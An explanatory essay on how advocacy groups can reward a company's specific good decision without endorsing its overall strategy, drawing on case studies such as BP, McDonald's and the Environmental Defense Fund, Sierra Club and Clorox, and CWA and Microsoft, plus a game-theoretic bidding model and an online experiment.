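# How advocates can reward a company's good decision without endorsing its overall strategy

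## Corporate campaigns and the problem of mixed conduct

A corporate campaign is an organized effort to change a company's conduct by acting on the company directly rather than through a legislature or court. Environmental groups, unions, churches and animal-rights organizations run them. *Going Head to Head* (Baron 2003) describes one from the summer of 2000, when Greenpeace wanted Coca-Cola to stop using hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, in its drinks machines. Greenpeace produced a poster of Coca-Cola's polar bears on a melting ice cap and urged people to paste copies on the machines. It timed the poster for the Sydney Olympics, which Coca-Cola was sponsoring. The company announced that it would eliminate the gases from its refrigeration by the 2004 Games.

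Nobody took that outcome to mean that Greenpeace approved of Coca-Cola in general. The problem is harder when a company grants advocates something they want while its main business moves in a direction they oppose. The advocates then have to decide whether to reward the good decision, and how to do so without endorsing the company as a whole.

### How a campaign proceeds

Advocates begin by choosing an issue and a target. According to Baron, a good issue is simple to state, strikes many people as a moral matter and is one reporters will want to cover. A good target sells to the public and has customers who can easily switch to a competitor, as drivers can between petrol stations, so a maker of machine tools is much harder to reach.

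Campaigners also study what management seems to care about. For *We Really Have to Hit Them Where it Hurts*, Woods (2019) interviewed 21 campaigners and examined 60 campaigns, and found that campaigners place companies on a scale from those that protect their reputation to those that care mainly about profit. One campaigner contrasted Gap, which had built a reputation as an ethical clothing chain, with Walmart: "they really don't care how ethical you think they are." If that is right, praise would influence Walmart about as little as blame does.

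The campaign then makes a demand, which separates it from ordinary complaint. According to *Private Politics Daily* (Breitinger and Bonardi, 2016), most criticism of companies on the internet and in the press lacks an identified group behind it, a specific demand and a precise threat. A campaign has all three. When the Rainforest Action Network targeted the bank Citigroup in 2000, its letter told the bank to stop funding the destruction of primary forest for timber, mining or oil exploration, and to shift its capital from fossil fuels to renewable energy. The letter was specific enough for the bank to work out what it would have to do, and for outsiders to check whether it had done it.

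Most groups would rather settle before going public, and 19 of Woods's 21 campaigners said they wanted to talk to the company first. But few companies reply, and many of those that do offer promises the campaigners regard as empty, so serious talks rarely start until the campaign is public. The groups therefore begin with steps that take few resources, such as reports, petitions and mass emails, and keep protests, blockades and lawsuits in reserve. Talks may continue in private while the same group attacks the company in the press.

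If the pressure works, the company makes a concession, and someone then has to check that it is carried out. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Dhaka collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,000 people, more than 70 clothing companies, most of them European, signed a legally binding agreement on factory safety. American retailers mostly preferred a voluntary one. Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014), in *Private Politics and Public Interest*, point out that a voluntary agreement has to be self-enforcing, for instance through a credible threat to restart the campaign against any company that fails to comply. Woods's campaigners described doing this. They keep watching a company after a deal and include any broken promise in their next round of accusations.

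How advocates campaign affects this last stage. Oxfam America's *'Critical Friends'*, a campaigner's account of three years of pressing ten large food and drink companies, describes the charity as both watchdog and adviser once a company has made a commitment. Oxfam avoided attacks on chief executives and calls for boycotts, partly because the two sides would have to work together afterwards and resentment would make that harder.

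### How the pressure reaches a company

A campaign can put pressure on a company through its customers, its staff, its investors, the press and public officials. Shell came under pressure from four of these groups within two months when it tried to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage structure of 14,500 tons. According to Baron, Greenpeace activists boarded the structure in the North Sea on April 30, 1995, with nine journalists who broadcast the occupation by satellite. On May 22 the workers' representatives on the supervisory board of Shell's German company declared their "concern and outrage". In June sales at German Shell stations fell by 20 to 30 percent, and in some areas by 40. The mayor of Leipzig banned Shell fuel from city vehicles, and on June 19 the German economics minister announced that the ministry would join the boycott. Shell gave up the plan that month.

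Pressure of this kind is a strong tool for advocates whether or not they are right, and this campaign was a poor guide to the plan's merits. Soon afterwards, an article in *Nature* concluded that sinking the structure would probably have done minimal harm, and Greenpeace apologized for estimating that there were 5,000 tons of oil sludge on board, when Shell's figure was about 100.

Brent Spar is also unusual in how much it reduced sales. In Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, the sociologist Brayden King says that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue. People keep buying out of habit, and those who join a boycott may never have been customers. Animal-rights activists, for example, were not eating at KFC before they boycotted it. King finds that the amount of press attention best predicts a boycott's success.

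Investors seem to respond to that attention as well. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, measured share prices around the announcement of American boycotts between 1990 and 2005. On average, the target's share price ended up 0.46 percent lower than King would otherwise have expected. That drop is small, but the losses could build, because each new day of coverage lowered the price more when the boycott had already drawn more articles. Companies near the top of *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired firms suffered less at the announcement, but they drew 4.4 times as much further coverage as unranked companies.

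Boycotts also affect how public officials treat a company, which is easy to overlook. Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Timothy Werner, who study business and politics, examined 203 boycotts and found that politicians distance themselves from the targets. McDonnell told Knowledge at Wharton that boycotts are associated with a near doubling of the campaign contributions that politicians return, fewer invitations to testify in Congress, and a loss of government contracts worth roughly $167 million in one quarter. But Werner said in an interview with Brooks in *Q&A* that boycotted firms adapt by shifting from political committee contributions to lobbying and personal donations from their chief executives, which outsiders find harder to trace.

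Staff matter mostly over the longer term. Abito and colleagues note that a damaged reputation can make it harder for a company to recruit and to raise capital.

Campaigns are still unreliable. By the estimates that King cites, at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession, and Baron suspects that most boycotts would count as failures if records included the obscure ones. But counting wins understates the influence of campaigns, because companies also change their policies early to avoid becoming targets. Baron compares this to a president's veto, which shapes many bills that the president never has to reject.

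### Why most campaigns threaten and few promise

*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) sets out the standard theory, in which a campaign consists of a demand, a reward if the company complies and a harm if it refuses. The promised reward has the same standing in the theory as the threatened harm, but Abito and colleagues observe that most campaigns only threaten harm and offer no reward such as an endorsement.

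Baron and Diermeier give several reasons why advocates tend to use threats rather than rewards. Rewards can be hard to deliver. A small group can embarrass a company by giving a report to a journalist, but it would struggle to send the company enough new customers to matter. Advocates also pick companies that are likely to give in, so they seldom have to carry out a threat, but they would have to deliver a promised reward every time a company agreed.

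A reward on its own raises the profits of the activity that advocates dislike and can attract more investment in it, while harm lowers those profits and discourages investment. For example, paying a polluting business to pollute a little less also makes that business slightly more attractive to investors.

Threats also influence more companies than rewards do. *Inducing Corporate Social Responsibility* (Mackey, Mackey and colleagues, 2020) models a large investor who can either reward the most responsible firms or punish the least responsible. In the model, the threat of punishment leads many managers to improve so they can avoid it, while a reward motivates only those who expect to win it. Offering tiers such as gold, silver and bronze can narrow that gap, and punishment works better only under certain conditions, including that the managers themselves bear much of the cost of a public fight.

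Advocates do sometimes reward companies. Baron (2012) distinguishes activists who confront companies from those who cooperate with them and offer expertise. The group Environmental Defense cooperated with McDonald's in 1990, when critics were attacking the chain's packaging, and a joint task force produced 40 steps meant to cut its solid waste by 80 percent. Shoppers sometimes organize a "buycott", buying from a company to support its stand. Greenpeace has published a list of responsible makers of tissue paper. Woods found that campaigners often combine this sort of praise with a reprimand for the company they are targeting, so that praising one firm adds to the target's embarrassment.

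The most common reward is for advocates to stop attacking the company, which is easy to miss because it involves no visible action. Even a campaign based entirely on threats depends on this reward, because a company that is still attacked after doing what the campaigners asked learns that giving in brings no relief.

### When a company does one good thing

A hypothetical oil company spends heavily to find and repair leaks of methane, a potent greenhouse gas, at its existing wells. In the same year, it buys the rights to drill in several new fields. An environmental group has demanded the repairs for years but believes the new drilling will do far more harm than the repairs will do good.

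If the group keeps quiet, it wastes an incentive it could have offered. The managers who argued for the repairs then have nothing to show their colleagues, and rival companies see no advantage in making similar repairs.

Suppose instead that the group calls the company a climate leader. The company can then use praise meant for the repairs to support its drilling, by quoting it to officials who issue drilling permits, to investors and to engineers weighing a job offer.

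Or the group may denounce the company exactly as it did before, because it is still an oil company. Even if the criticism is sincere and accurate, the repairs will have gained the company nothing with this group, and the next proposal to spend money on leaks will be easier to reject. Some advocates knowingly accept this. A member of The Other 98% told Woods that "Exxon can't do a thing to make us like them." Someone who objects to a company's existence has little reason to reward its better decisions, at least as a way of reforming it.

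BP's experience in the late 1990s was close to the invented case. In May 1997 its chief executive, John Browne, said in a speech at Stanford University that it was time to consider climate policy, and the company later set a goal of cutting its own carbon dioxide emissions by 10 percent. In December 1997 Chris Rose of Greenpeace, whom Baron quotes, observed that BP was the first major oil company to favor policies to reduce such emissions. He also went beyond that particular position to describe the company itself, calling it one of "the good guys in this industry." By August 1998 another Greenpeace campaigner, Matthew Spencer, was describing BP as "an aggressive company looking for new oil reserves."

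Baron's account does not settle whether the early praise helped BP to drill, but it does show that critics could hold the company to its green image. They did so when they opposed its plans to drill in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska, and in November 2002 BP left the lobbying group trying to open the refuge. Anyone judging a frontier AI developer (a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability) faces the same difficulty when the developer accepts a costly safety measure while racing to build a stronger model.

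The distinction in Rose's two remarks needs fixed terms. A company's *overall strategy* is its main course of action, such as expanding oil production. An *endorsement* is a statement or act that recommends the company or that strategy as a whole. A *selective signal* is public praise or criticism of one named decision. A *reward* is anything of value that an advocate gives a company because of a decision: praise, business, a better rating, political support or an end to a campaign. A selective signal can therefore be a reward, but many rewards are not signals. Some rewards, such as a large order from a new customer, help the whole company even when they are given for a narrow reason.

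The obvious response to the oil company is to credit it for the repairs and oppose the new fields, perhaps in the same statement. Whether that would work depends on three separate questions.

One question is whether advocates can praise a company's decision without seeming to endorse the company. An advocacy group chooses its words, but a newspaper may shorten them, the company may quote only part of them in an advertisement, and readers may remember only that environmentalists like the company.

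Praise may not change what companies do, even if its audience understands it as intended. For example, a company might repair methane leaks for the money, since methane is the main ingredient of natural gas, which it can sell. Praising the repairs would then have no effect on its behavior.

The group also has to decide when to give credit. It could do so when the company announces the repairs, when an inspector confirms that the leaks have stopped, or only after the company has kept them fixed for some years. Early credit may help the managers who are still arguing for the budget, but it may also go to a company that never does the work.

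## What praise, reward and endorsement each commit an advocate to

An environmental group that wants to reward the hypothetical oil company for its methane repairs could mention them in a report, praise them, buy the company's fuel, certify its wells or recommend the company to investors. People might call any of these "support", but they commit the group to different claims. One way to tell these claims apart is to ask what would prove each one wrong.

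### Five acts and what would make each one wrong

The group makes the smallest commitment when it acknowledges a fact, such as that the company repaired 400 leaking wells last year. That claim would be false if an inspector found only 250 repaired wells, but the new drilling has no bearing on whether it is true. Even a group that wants the company to close can acknowledge the repairs without contradicting itself.

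When the group credits the decision, it also claims that the company chose to make the repairs and that this was better than what the company would otherwise have done. A critic could answer that a regulator had already ordered the work, or that the repairs did not reduce the leaks. The claim does not depend on the managers having good motives.

The reason an advocate gives for a material reward can be false, although the reward itself makes no claim. Suppose a city says that it is buying the company's fuel because of the repairs. If the company was the cheapest bidder and would have won the contract anyway, the city has misled people. The city cannot limit the reward's effects through careful wording, since the company can spend the money on drilling. Cooperation with an advocate can also protect a company from criticism. Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, note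 that Walmart began working with the Environmental Defense Fund in 2005 and gained expertise, a better reputation and partial protection from more confrontational environmental groups. Such protection can extend to conduct that the cooperating group never looked at.

A certifier claims that a company meets every requirement of a stated standard. A single unmet requirement makes the certificate wrong, even if the company is otherwise admirable, but conduct the standard doesn't cover has no effect on whether it is correct, however terrible that conduct is. The claim lasts as long as the certificate is in force, so the certifier has to keep checking.

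An endorsement is the easiest of these claims to defeat, because a serious enough harm anywhere in the business defeats it. The new oil fields have no bearing on whether the company made the repairs or whether the repairs met a standard, but they are a strong reason not to tell people to invest in the company.

Advocates can move from one act to another within a few words, as Chris Rose of Greenpeace did with BP.

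### Five questions to ask about any praise

These differences suggest a test with five questions: what the advocate is praising, by which standard, compared with whom, for how long, and what the advocate received in return.

The object of the praise matters most, because credit becomes endorsement as its object widens from one decision to the whole company. The standard matters because a measurable one, such as a leak rate, lets anyone with the right instrument check the claim, which isn't possible with a word like "responsible". A comparison is needed because "better" could mean better than last year, than the law requires or than other oil companies, and a company can lead its industry while doing great harm. The period matters because repaired wells can start leaking again.

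What the advocate received affects how far other people should rely on its claim, but not whether the claim is true. Most readers cannot measure methane themselves, so they are trusting the group's judgment, and a payment gives them a reason to trust it less. New members, publicity and access to managers can also influence what a group is willing to say.

A statement that passes the test might read: "Independent measurements show that this company's existing wells leaked 0.5 percent of their gas this year, down from 2 percent last year and below the industry average of 1.5 percent. We will check again next year. We have taken nothing from the company, and we oppose its new fields." This is duller than calling the company a climate leader, but the company would find it much harder to use in support of a drilling permit.

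### The white list and the "unfair" list

The National Consumers' League, an American organization of shoppers formed in 1899, came close to answering all five questions. In *The Consumers' League*, the league's secretary, Florence Kelley, described two ways it rewarded employers. The New York league published a White List of shops where its members preferred to buy, and the national league let approved makers of women's underwear use its label.

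Shops on the White List had to come close to a published "Standard of a Fair House". The standard called for equal pay for equal work regardless of sex and at least six dollars a week for experienced women. It also set a working day of eight to six with 45 minutes for lunch, at least a week's paid vacation, and a minimum working age of fourteen. A committee visited the shops, interviewed managers, received complaints and got to know employees, partly through clubs for working girls. The list grew from eight shops to forty.

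Kelley wrote only that the league believed the listed shops "approximate most nearly" to the standard, so a shop could be on the list and still fall short. The label was stricter, because a manufacturer had to sign a contract to do all its work on its own premises, employ nobody under sixteen, require no more than ten hours a day and sixty a week, and obey the state's factory law. Anyone who found a fifteen-year-old working in the factory could show that it had broken the contract. But the contract set no wage, so a shopper who took the label as a sign of good pay was assuming something the league had not claimed.

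The league also treated its approval as temporary. When it dropped a shop, members moved their accounts to shops still on the list and told the dropped shop why. Kelley wrote that no shop had been willing to stay off the list and the league reinstated each one once it complied. She mentioned no payments from shops or manufacturers.

Unions in the same period published lists of employers to avoid. The American Federation of Labor printed "Unfair" and "We Don't Patronize" lists in its magazine, and it added the Buck's Stove and Range Company after a dispute over working hours. The company went to court, and an appeals court order of March 1909 barred the federation from including the firm on any such list, "in print or otherwise", according to the Samuel Gompers Papers. The Supreme Court dismissed the appeals over that order as moot in 1911. In the related contempt case, according to the First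 Amendment Encyclopedia, it rejected the argument that freedom of speech protected people who defied an injunction. The union leaders still escaped punishment because the lower courts had confused civil with criminal contempt.

Unions also risked heavy damages. In *Loewe v. Lawlor* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a boycott meant to force a manufacturer to unionize could illegally restrain interstate trade, and that the manufacturer could sue for three times its losses. When the dispute returned in *Lawlor v. Loewe* (1915), the Court held that circulating a "we don't patronize" list among likely customers could break antitrust law even if no one had agreed to obey it, provided the unions intended to restrain interstate trade and succeeded.

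A union that put a firm on an "unfair" list accused it of wrongdoing, but a shop could be missing from the White List either because it had failed the standard or because the committee had never visited it. In practice the lists differed less, because a shop that the league dropped lost customers who told it why they were leaving.

### McDonald's and the Environmental Defense Fund

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) took a bigger risk with its reputation when it joined McDonald's in the 1990 task force on waste. Jackie Prince, an EDF scientist on the task force, later said in a University of Michigan lecture that her colleagues had feared accusations of "sleeping with the enemy", Kate Kellogg reported.

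EDF and McDonald's set ground rules to protect themselves, as the Los Angeles Times reported at the time in *McDonald's to Do Away With Foam Packages*. EDF would take no payment, and McDonald's could not use EDF's name for promotion. McDonald's did not have to follow EDF's advice, and the two had not agreed to issue a joint report. In Kellogg's account, they also "agreed to disagree".

The first result came on November 1, 1990, when McDonald's announced that it would replace its foam hamburger boxes with paper packaging. Shortly before, the company had told EDF that it planned to extend foam recycling to all its restaurants, and EDF had argued against the plan. According to the Los Angeles Times, the deciding argument was that paper would work as well as foam for the restaurants and cut packaging volume by 90 percent. Recycling could not achieve the same reduction because customers carried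 60 percent of the packages out of the restaurants. The environmental columnist Meadows (1990) put the reduction at 37,500 tons of foam a year.

An advocate could credit McDonald's for this change in packaging, and say how much better it was than the recycling plan, without implying anything about the company's beef or wages. The credit also wouldn't depend on what the company thought of the science. The president of its American operations said some studies had found foam environmentally sound, but "our customers just don't feel good about it."

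The task force published its full plan in April 1991. Ruta and Langert (2010), executives at EDF and McDonald's, reported that in the decade after the plan, McDonald's eliminated 300 million pounds of packaging and cut restaurant waste by 30 percent. The plan had aimed for 80 percent. The two percentages may not measure the same waste, but the gap is a good reason for advocates to date any praise and to say whether it is for a plan or a result.

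EDF took no money, but it gained the chance to test changes across the chain, which Prince described as "8,500 labs" with 18 million customers. EDF also hoped to create a model that other companies would copy. These benefits fit the group's mission, but they also gave it a stake in the project looking successful.

The rule against promotional use of EDF's name also left a gap. The partners eventually wrote a joint report, and in July 1994 McDonald's barrister questioned Robert Langert about it during the company's libel case against two British campaigners. According to the transcript published by McSpotlight (1994), the barrister observed that the report's tone was "complimentary of or favourable to" McDonald's and asked who had written it. Langert replied that both organizations had. McDonald's could therefore use EDF's co-authorship against other critics without putting EDF's name in an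 advertisement.

EDF's later agreements went further. *Catalyzing Environmental Results* (Fastiggi, 1999) sets out the rules that EDF and the Pew Charitable Trusts, a foundation, developed for such partnerships. The advocates could withdraw at any time, add a dissenting statement to the final report, describe the project as they saw fit, and campaign freely during and after it. A group willing to use those rights can credit a company's packaging and criticize its other conduct on the same day.

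### The Sierra Club and Clorox

In January 2008 Clorox, best known for bleach, launched a line of plant-based cleaners called Green Works. It announced an alliance with the Sierra Club, one of the largest American environmental groups, whose logo would appear on the bottles from April, according to Clorox's *Green Works™ Cleaners* (2008). The club received a share of the proceeds, which came to $645,000 for 2009 and more than $1.1 million over two years, according to Clorox's *Green Works® Natural Cleaners and Sierra Club® Celebrate Two-Year Anniversary* (2010).

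The club was praising a line of products, but its executive director, Carl Pope, warned in an interview with Reuters Events against labelling whole companies green. He cited General Electric, which he said was doing well in the 20 percent of its business that its environmental program covered but had no green goals for the rest.

The standard was much less clear. Pope said the club had examined the product, its ingredients, the company and its practices, but members complained that they could not tell how thoroughly. Green Works also carried a logo from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which recognized the cleaners for using safer chemistry. Shoppers could find out what the agency's logo meant, but the Sierra Club had published no criteria for its own.

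It was unclear whether the club was recommending anything at all. Clorox stated in a footnote to its 2010 announcement that its use of the logo "does not constitute sponsorship or endorsement of any company or product." Yet Pope told Reuters Events that the cleaners sold well partly because consumers trusted the club's endorsement. If the footnote was right, those shoppers were relying on a recommendation the club had not made. Whether people notice such disclaimers would have to be tested, but an advocate should not depend on its audience missing them.

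Payment made the problem worse because it depended on sales, so the club earned more when more shoppers trusted the logo. At first the club would not disclose the amount. The Spokesman-Review's *Sierra Club feeling heat over Clorox partnership* reported that all six members of a local executive committee in northern Michigan resigned over the deal. They objected to the company, which the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization, had named in 2004 as one of a "dangerous dozen" chemical firms. The group had contended that an accidental release from Clorox's plants could endanger about 14 million people.

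The club also fell out with its 35,000-member Florida chapter, whose leaders had strongly criticized the deal. In March 2008 the national board removed those leaders and suspended the chapter for four years, according to *Before You Write That Next Check to the Sierra Club* (Harper's Magazine, 2008). This sequence made it harder for outsiders to believe that the club was still free to criticize its partner, though it does not prove that the board acted because of Clorox.

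None of this shows that the cleaners were bad products, and a narrow claim about their ingredients may well have been true. But the club gave people few ways to check that claim, and its financial interest gave them a reason to doubt its judgment.

### The union that backed Microsoft's purchase of Activision

On June 13, 2022, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a large union, announced an agreement with Microsoft, which was trying to buy the video game company Activision Blizzard. Microsoft promised to stay neutral if Activision's workers wanted to join a union. Under the other main terms, workers could talk freely with colleagues and union representatives about joining, use a simplified process to choose, and keep their choice private. Disputes the two sides could not settle would go to fast arbitration (CWA, 2022). NABET-CWA's *CWA and Microsoft Announce Historic Labor Neutrality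 Agreement* adds that union organizers would have access to the workplace and that a neutral third party would oversee the vote.

This concession is easy to assess because an arbitrator can decide whether Microsoft stayed neutral. The agreement was the first of its kind in the technology industry, according to the NYC Central Labor Council's *CWA, Microsoft Announce Groundbreaking Labor Neutrality Agreement* (2022), and it covered most of Activision's almost 7,000 American employees.

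The union's reward is harder to assess. Its president said that the agreement addressed the union's earlier concerns about the purchase and that "as a result, we support its approval." The union went from crediting a labor policy to recommending a takeover that was central to Microsoft's strategy in games. Regulators had to consider the takeover's effect on workers and on competition, and a promise of neutrality toward unions does not address the latter. The union could have said that its labor objections were resolved and that it took no position on the rest. That would still have helped Microsoft by removing an opponent.

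The union also stood to gain thousands of new members from the agreement. There was nothing improper in this, since recruiting members is part of a union's job, but it is a reason to give the union's view of the takeover less weight than its view of the neutrality terms.

The reward did not bring quick approval. Fortune (2023) reported that the pledge was meant to appeal to American regulators worried about how mergers affect workers, but that the Federal Trade Commission still sued to block the purchase in December 2022. The union benefited before the case was over, when game testers at ZeniMax, which Microsoft already owned, formed the company's first American union around the start of 2023. Fortune credited the pending takeover with speeding up their campaign.

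Microsoft (2023) reaffirmed its commitment to the agreement when it completed the purchase that October. By then the union had supported the deal for sixteen months, but Microsoft's obligations at Activision would not begin for another 60 days. The union could no longer take back its help with the approval. If Microsoft broke the agreement, the union would have to rely on arbitration and public criticism.

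### When a good decision helps a bad strategy

A decision is separable from a strategy if the strategy would work about as well without it. McDonald's change of packaging was nearly separable, because the chain could sell hamburgers in paper or in foam, although the change also quieted some critics. The neutrality agreement was not separable from the takeover, because it could take effect at Activision only if the purchase went through, and it was meant to make approval more likely.

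Whether a decision can be separated from a company's strategy matters only when the advocate opposes that strategy. Clorox's chief executive, Don Knauss, told PBS NewsHour that sustainability was one of three "irreversible" trends around which the company looked for new products. Pope wanted sales of natural cleaners to grow, so he had no reason to object.

Whether a decision is separable from a company's strategy can also change with circumstances. The oil company's methane repairs are separable from its new drilling until a regulator says that it will let only companies with few leaks open new fields. From then on, the repairs help the company get permission to drill. A frontier AI developer's safety measure raises the same question if it also helps the developer win permission or customers for a more powerful model.

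There is a serious argument that praising a decision that is inseparable from a company's strategy always partly endorses the strategy. Calling a decision good means that the world is better for it, so if one of its main effects is to help the strategy succeed, an honest judgment has to include that effect. An advocate who praises the repairs without considering the drilling permit has ignored a harm. An advocate who has considered the permit and still praises the repairs has accepted some help to the drilling in exchange for their benefits. The praise may help the company win the permit even if the advocate didn't intend it to.

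Pope's successor at the Sierra Club, Michael Brune, adopted a rule that fits this argument. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sierra Club leader departs amid discontent over group’s direction*, he let the Clorox contract expire and said the club would not associate with any company that sells a green line but refuses to address the damage its other products do. The rule is easy to apply and protects the club's reputation, but it also means that such a company gets nothing from the club for improving one product.

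Praise compares one option with another, and dropping the strategy need not be one of them. Suppose an advocate believes that no takeover would be best, a takeover with union rights second best, and a takeover without them worst. In praising an agreement to protect union rights, the advocate ranks a takeover with those rights above one without them. Endorsing the takeover would mean ranking it above no takeover, and the advocate believes no takeover would be better.

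The reply works only if the agreement reduces the harm of a takeover by enough to outweigh making the takeover more likely. Suppose that an opponent thinks a takeover would do 100 units of harm, or 70 with a neutrality agreement. The agreement reduces the expected harm if 70*q* is less than 100*p*, where *p* is the chance of the takeover without the agreement and *q* is the chance with it. If the agreement raises the chance from 60 to 70 percent, the expected harm falls from 60 to 49, and the opponent can consistently welcome the agreement while hoping that regulators block the deal. If it raises the chance from 60 to 90 percent, the expected harm rises to 63, and the opponent should wish that nobody had signed it. With a starting chance of 60 percent, the break-even point is about 86 percent.

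So the word "always" goes too far. An advocate can consistently praise an inseparable decision and oppose the strategy if the decision does enough good to outweigh the help it gives the strategy, including any help from the praise itself. This reasoning does not cover a reward that consists of helping the strategy. An opponent of the takeover could praise the neutrality agreement and still ask regulators to block the purchase, but it could not ask them to approve the purchase and call that praise for the agreement alone.

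## How a reward enters a company's calculation

Suppose a company is deciding whether to repair its methane leaks, and the repairs would reduce its profit by *x*. An environmental group offers a reward worth *r*, such as an endorsement that attracts customers, and the company expects a hostile campaign that would do *h* in damage. If the company can get the reward and avoid the campaign only by making the repairs, it gains from making them whenever *x* is less than *r* + *h*. With a reward of 10 and threatened damage of 40, it would accept any cost below 50.

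Adding the 10 for the reward to the 40 for the harm is right only if both depend on the company's decision. If critics will attack the company whatever it does, repairs won't prevent the 40 in harm, so it will spend at most 10 on them. If the group will praise the company whatever it does, repairs won't earn the 10, so it will spend at most 40.

The calculation gets harder when a rival wants the same reward, when a good reputation outlasts the decision that earned it, and when the repairs take engineers away from other work. Economists have modeled each of these cases.

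### Two companies bidding for one group's approval

*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* models two companies facing two activist groups. One group is cooperative but can work with only one company, as in the World Wildlife Fund's Climate Savers program, which picks a single company in an industry. The other group is confrontational and campaigns against whichever company the first group turns down. The companies therefore bid for the cooperative group's approval, each offering a concession measured by the profit it would give up. The company the group picks makes its concession, collects the reward and escapes the campaign. The other company gives in to the campaign and suffers the harm *h*.

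If everyone knew that the group would take the larger offer, each company would bid the full *r* + *h*, or 50 in the example, because any lower bid would lose to a slightly higher one. The winner would pay 50 and receive 10, leaving it 40 worse off, the same as the loser.

Companies are rarely so sure how a group will choose. The model represents this doubt as an unknown amount of favoritism toward company A. The group picks A if A's offer plus the favoritism at least matches the rival's offer. The companies know only that the favoritism lies between a low value *L* and a high value *H*, with every value in between equally likely. *L* can be negative, in which case the group might prefer the rival.

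Each company then faces a trade-off, because a higher bid is more likely to win but costs more if it does. In equilibrium, meaning that neither company could do better by changing only its own bid, the results are as follows when both face the same threat:

- A offers *r* + *h* − (2*H* − *L*)/3.
- The rival offers *r* + *h* − (*H* − 2*L*)/3.
- The group picks A with probability (2*H* − *L*) / 3(*H* − *L*).

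One more unit of reward raises both offers by one unit, and so does one more unit of threatened harm.

Suppose the reward is again 10 and the harm 40, and the group's favoritism toward A ranges from −2 to 8, with an average of 3. A offers 50 − 6 = 44 and its rival offers 50 − 4 = 46. The group still picks A whenever its favoritism is greater than the gap of 2, which happens 60 percent of the time.

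A has no reason to change its offer of 44. At that offer, A ends up 34 worse off if it wins and 40 worse off if it loses, so winning is worth 6. Bidding one unit more would raise A's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, for an expected gain of 0.6. But A would also pay the extra unit in the 60 percent of cases where it would have won anyway, for an expected loss of 0.6.

A known favorite therefore concedes less than its rival and still wins more often. The group loses little from this. If its favoritism were centered on zero, ranging from −5 to 5, both companies would offer 45. With the tilt toward A, the average winning offer is 44.8. Most of the shortfall from 50 comes from the companies' uncertainty about the group, which makes a higher bid less certain to win.

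Favoritism matters more to the companies. On average, A expects to end up 36.4 worse off and its rival 38.4, so the favorite is better off by 2. That could help the advocate, because a group known to prefer companies with good records gives a company a reason to build one before any bidding starts. The advocate would then get a slightly lower concession later in exchange for that earlier good conduct. But the advocate gets nothing in return if the favoritism comes from friendship with the chief executive or from general admiration that the company no longer has to earn. An advocate who wants to bargain with a company again therefore has a practical reason, apart from honesty, to praise the decision without declaring a fondness for the company.

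The confrontational group gives up more by being lenient. In the general version of the model, each company's offer depends two-thirds on the threat to itself and one-third on the threat to its rival. Suppose the confrontational group likes A and threatens it with only 30 of harm, while still threatening the rival with 40. A's offer falls from 44 to 37.3. The rival's offer also falls, from 46 to 42.7, because A is under less threat and is therefore easier to outbid.

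In this model, rewards do not make a disliked business more profitable, which is a worry Baron and Diermeier raise. If the group doubles the reward to 20, both offers rise by 10, and A still expects to end up 36.4 worse off. The companies bid against each other and give the whole reward back to the advocates as larger concessions.

This result requires two similar companies to compete for an approval that only one can have. If the group is willing to approve both, or if a company has no close rival, the company can offer the minimum the group would accept and keep part of the reward as profit. A certificate open to every company that meets a standard removes this competition, although it may reach more companies.

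Approval must also protect the company in practice. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* notes that this protection usually covers a single issue, so union-backed groups kept targeting Walmart while it worked with environmentalists. More radical groups may ignore it even on the same issue. In 2004, the Animal Rights Militia attacked two McDonald's restaurants in California while the animal-rights group PETA was cooperating with the company. If approval stopped only half of the threatened harm, it would be worth 30 to the companies instead of 50, and their offers would fall to 24 and 26.

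Finally, in the model, the winning company always does what it offered. A real group might find that the company bidding 46 would deliver only 30. The group would then be right to prefer the bid of 44 from a company that keeps its promises.

### How people chose between the companies

The formulas show what effect favoritism would have, but not whether people feel any or toward whom. To measure this, Baron, Neale and Rao ran an online experiment with people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They had 837 usable responses after removing people who had misunderstood the game.

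The issue was internet privacy. Two invented companies, Adcom and Tracker, could identify individual internet users for advertisers. Adcom had a basic privacy policy, which had already cost it $10 of a possible $100 in game money. Tracker had no policy and aimed only to maximize profit. Each participant played one of the companies, the cooperative group PrivacyPlus or the confrontational group Stryker. Approval from PrivacyPlus was worth $20 to a company, and an attack by Stryker would cost it $30, $45 or $52, depending on how much Stryker spent. (PrivacyPlus could pay for part of that spending.)

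The people playing PrivacyPlus received an offer from each company. A computer drew both offers at random from the same range, so neither company offered more on average. Still, 69 percent of the participants picked Adcom. Its existing $10 policy doesn't fully explain this preference, because 53 percent picked Adcom even when its offer was more than $10 lower than Tracker's.

Expected results may explain some of this, since participants who thought they were likely to get a strong privacy policy from the company they picked were also more likely to pick Adcom. Using a company's record to predict whether it will deliver can be sensible outside the game, but it was a mistake here because the offers were binding.

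Stryker's players were lenient as well. When they could set a separate budget for attacking each company, they spent an average of about $12 against Adcom and $21 against Tracker. The Tracker figure was about the same as when other participants had to choose one budget for both companies. The players had eased the pressure on Adcom, which had the better record, without increasing it on Tracker.

The people playing the companies seem to have expected some favoritism. Their offers averaged $8 to $14 below *r* + *h*, and Adcom's were lower than Tracker's. The researchers combined the players' choices in 120,000 simulated games for each version of the experiment. When both companies faced the same threat, Adcom offered roughly $2 less than Tracker and still won 67 to 70 percent of the time. From those results, the researchers estimated the average favoritism toward Adcom at about $3 to $3.60.

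Average offers rose with the threatened harm, as the model predicts. But the researchers had excluded anyone who lowered an offer when the threat went up, because they thought such players had probably made a mistake. That may be true, but the exclusion removed most of the answers that could have contradicted the prediction, which makes the finding weaker evidence for the model.

The stakes were also tiny. Participants earned between $1.00 and $1.50 for six to twelve minutes of play, and someone playing PrivacyPlus gave up only about 15 cents by accepting an offer $10 below the best one. Nobody played against a live opponent. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* states that the purpose was "not to test the theory" but to find out how large effects such as favoritism are, so the experiment does not independently confirm the model.

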